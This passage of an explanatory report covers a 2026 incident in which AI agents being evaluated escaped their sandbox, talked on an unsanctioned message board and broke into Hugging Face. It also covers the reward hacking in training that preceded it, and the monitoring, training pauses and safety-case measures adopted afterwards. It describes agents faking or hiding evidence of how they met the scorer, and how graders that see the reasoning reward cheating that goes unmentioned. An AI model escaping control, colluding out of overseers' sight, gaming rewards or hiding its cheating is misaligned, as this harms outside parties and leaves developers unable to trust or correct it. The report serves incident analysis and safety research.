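METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see. OpenAI had avoided training against the chain of thought, and had shared with METR incidents it found by monitoring internal use. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve the text before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

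### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published their own findings the same month, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

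Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack.

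OpenAI says the agents' motive was to find solutions online, whereas METR says they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the string of text that counted as proof of success. But in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they put a lot of work into faking or hiding the evidence. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, and the agents could have passed without this effort.

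### What is known about the training behind it

The break-in happened during an evaluation, so any effect of reward must have come from earlier training. OpenAI reviewed the training records of the model that did most of the damage, an internal research model not meant for release.

- In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.
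- Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it consisted of finding answers on public websites or in version histories.
- Agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when the expected tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned a reward by doing so. OpenAI shows this rise over part of one training run.
- The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant in one run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

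According to OpenAI, training rewarded some of the same kinds of behaviour that appeared in July. The claim that this reward caused the attack is an inference, because OpenAI does not report a comparison run with the faulty rewards removed. The rising rates come from automated reviews of the models' reasoning, and some of the rise may reflect agents getting better at finding loopholes. OpenAI's explanation of the message board is also partly conjecture. It believes that agents learned to cooperate through an official teamwork tool and then generalised this to channels they were not supposed to use.

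METR can't settle the matter because its investigation didn't cover the earlier training incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for outside researchers to investigate such incidents in depth. Their questions should include whether developers can trace the misbehaviour to specific reinforcement learning runs.

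The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that reinforcement learning teaches general habits that make cheating more likely, such as persisting, trying unlikely solutions and thinking about how an evaluator will score the work. Removing every known exploit would not remove these habits, because they also help with honest tasks. OpenAI's report fits this argument, since the agents it describes rarely gave up, and those with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board.

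How often the agents acted on whatever they had learned in training also depended heavily on how they were run. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that attacks on outside infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer when the agents ran with the software and instructions it uses in its products.

### Pauses in reinforcement learning

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while the company trained smaller models and collected more evidence about their behaviour. OpenAI paused partly because of the incident and partly because of early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

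OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough reviewers. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% of the computation used to run the monitored models.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. During the pause, it built a classifier to monitor these environments and modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Most of the company's reinforcement learning then resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed paused.

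OpenAI had another incident in September, when a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through the new system and found that an alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the September case is the better test because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July when it expanded the system.

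OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models by the end of September, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

### Safety cases for training runs

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

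The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports the proposal's recommendations that developers should avoid reinforcing reward hacks, use AI agents and manual review to clean up their training tasks, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought. If they did, a model that cheated without mentioning it would score better than one that cheated openly, and training would teach it to leave the cheating out of its reasoning.

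Hiding the reasoning from graders does not remove all of this pressure, because every token of the reasoning still gets credit from the rollout's final score. Penalising detected exploits still favours exploits that graders miss. Leaving flagged rollouts out of the update has a similar effect, because unflagged exploits stay in the batch and keep their reward. Cleaning up the tasks avoids the problem and matters most for impossible tasks, where cheating is the only way to score.

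According to IT之家, the proposal also says that several senior managers should each have a veto over a run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody confirms a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Otherwise, a model that has learned to cheat could pass the habit on to other models through the data it generates or the scores it gives them.

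OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's safety standards. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only if they have no live internet access. This restriction should prevent agents from looking up answers on public websites, one of the most common forms of cheating in the runs behind the July incident. It doesn't repair a flawed test suite or stop an agent from finding answers in files within its own environment.

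OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders examine its training. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. The team will assess several claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, and it plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.
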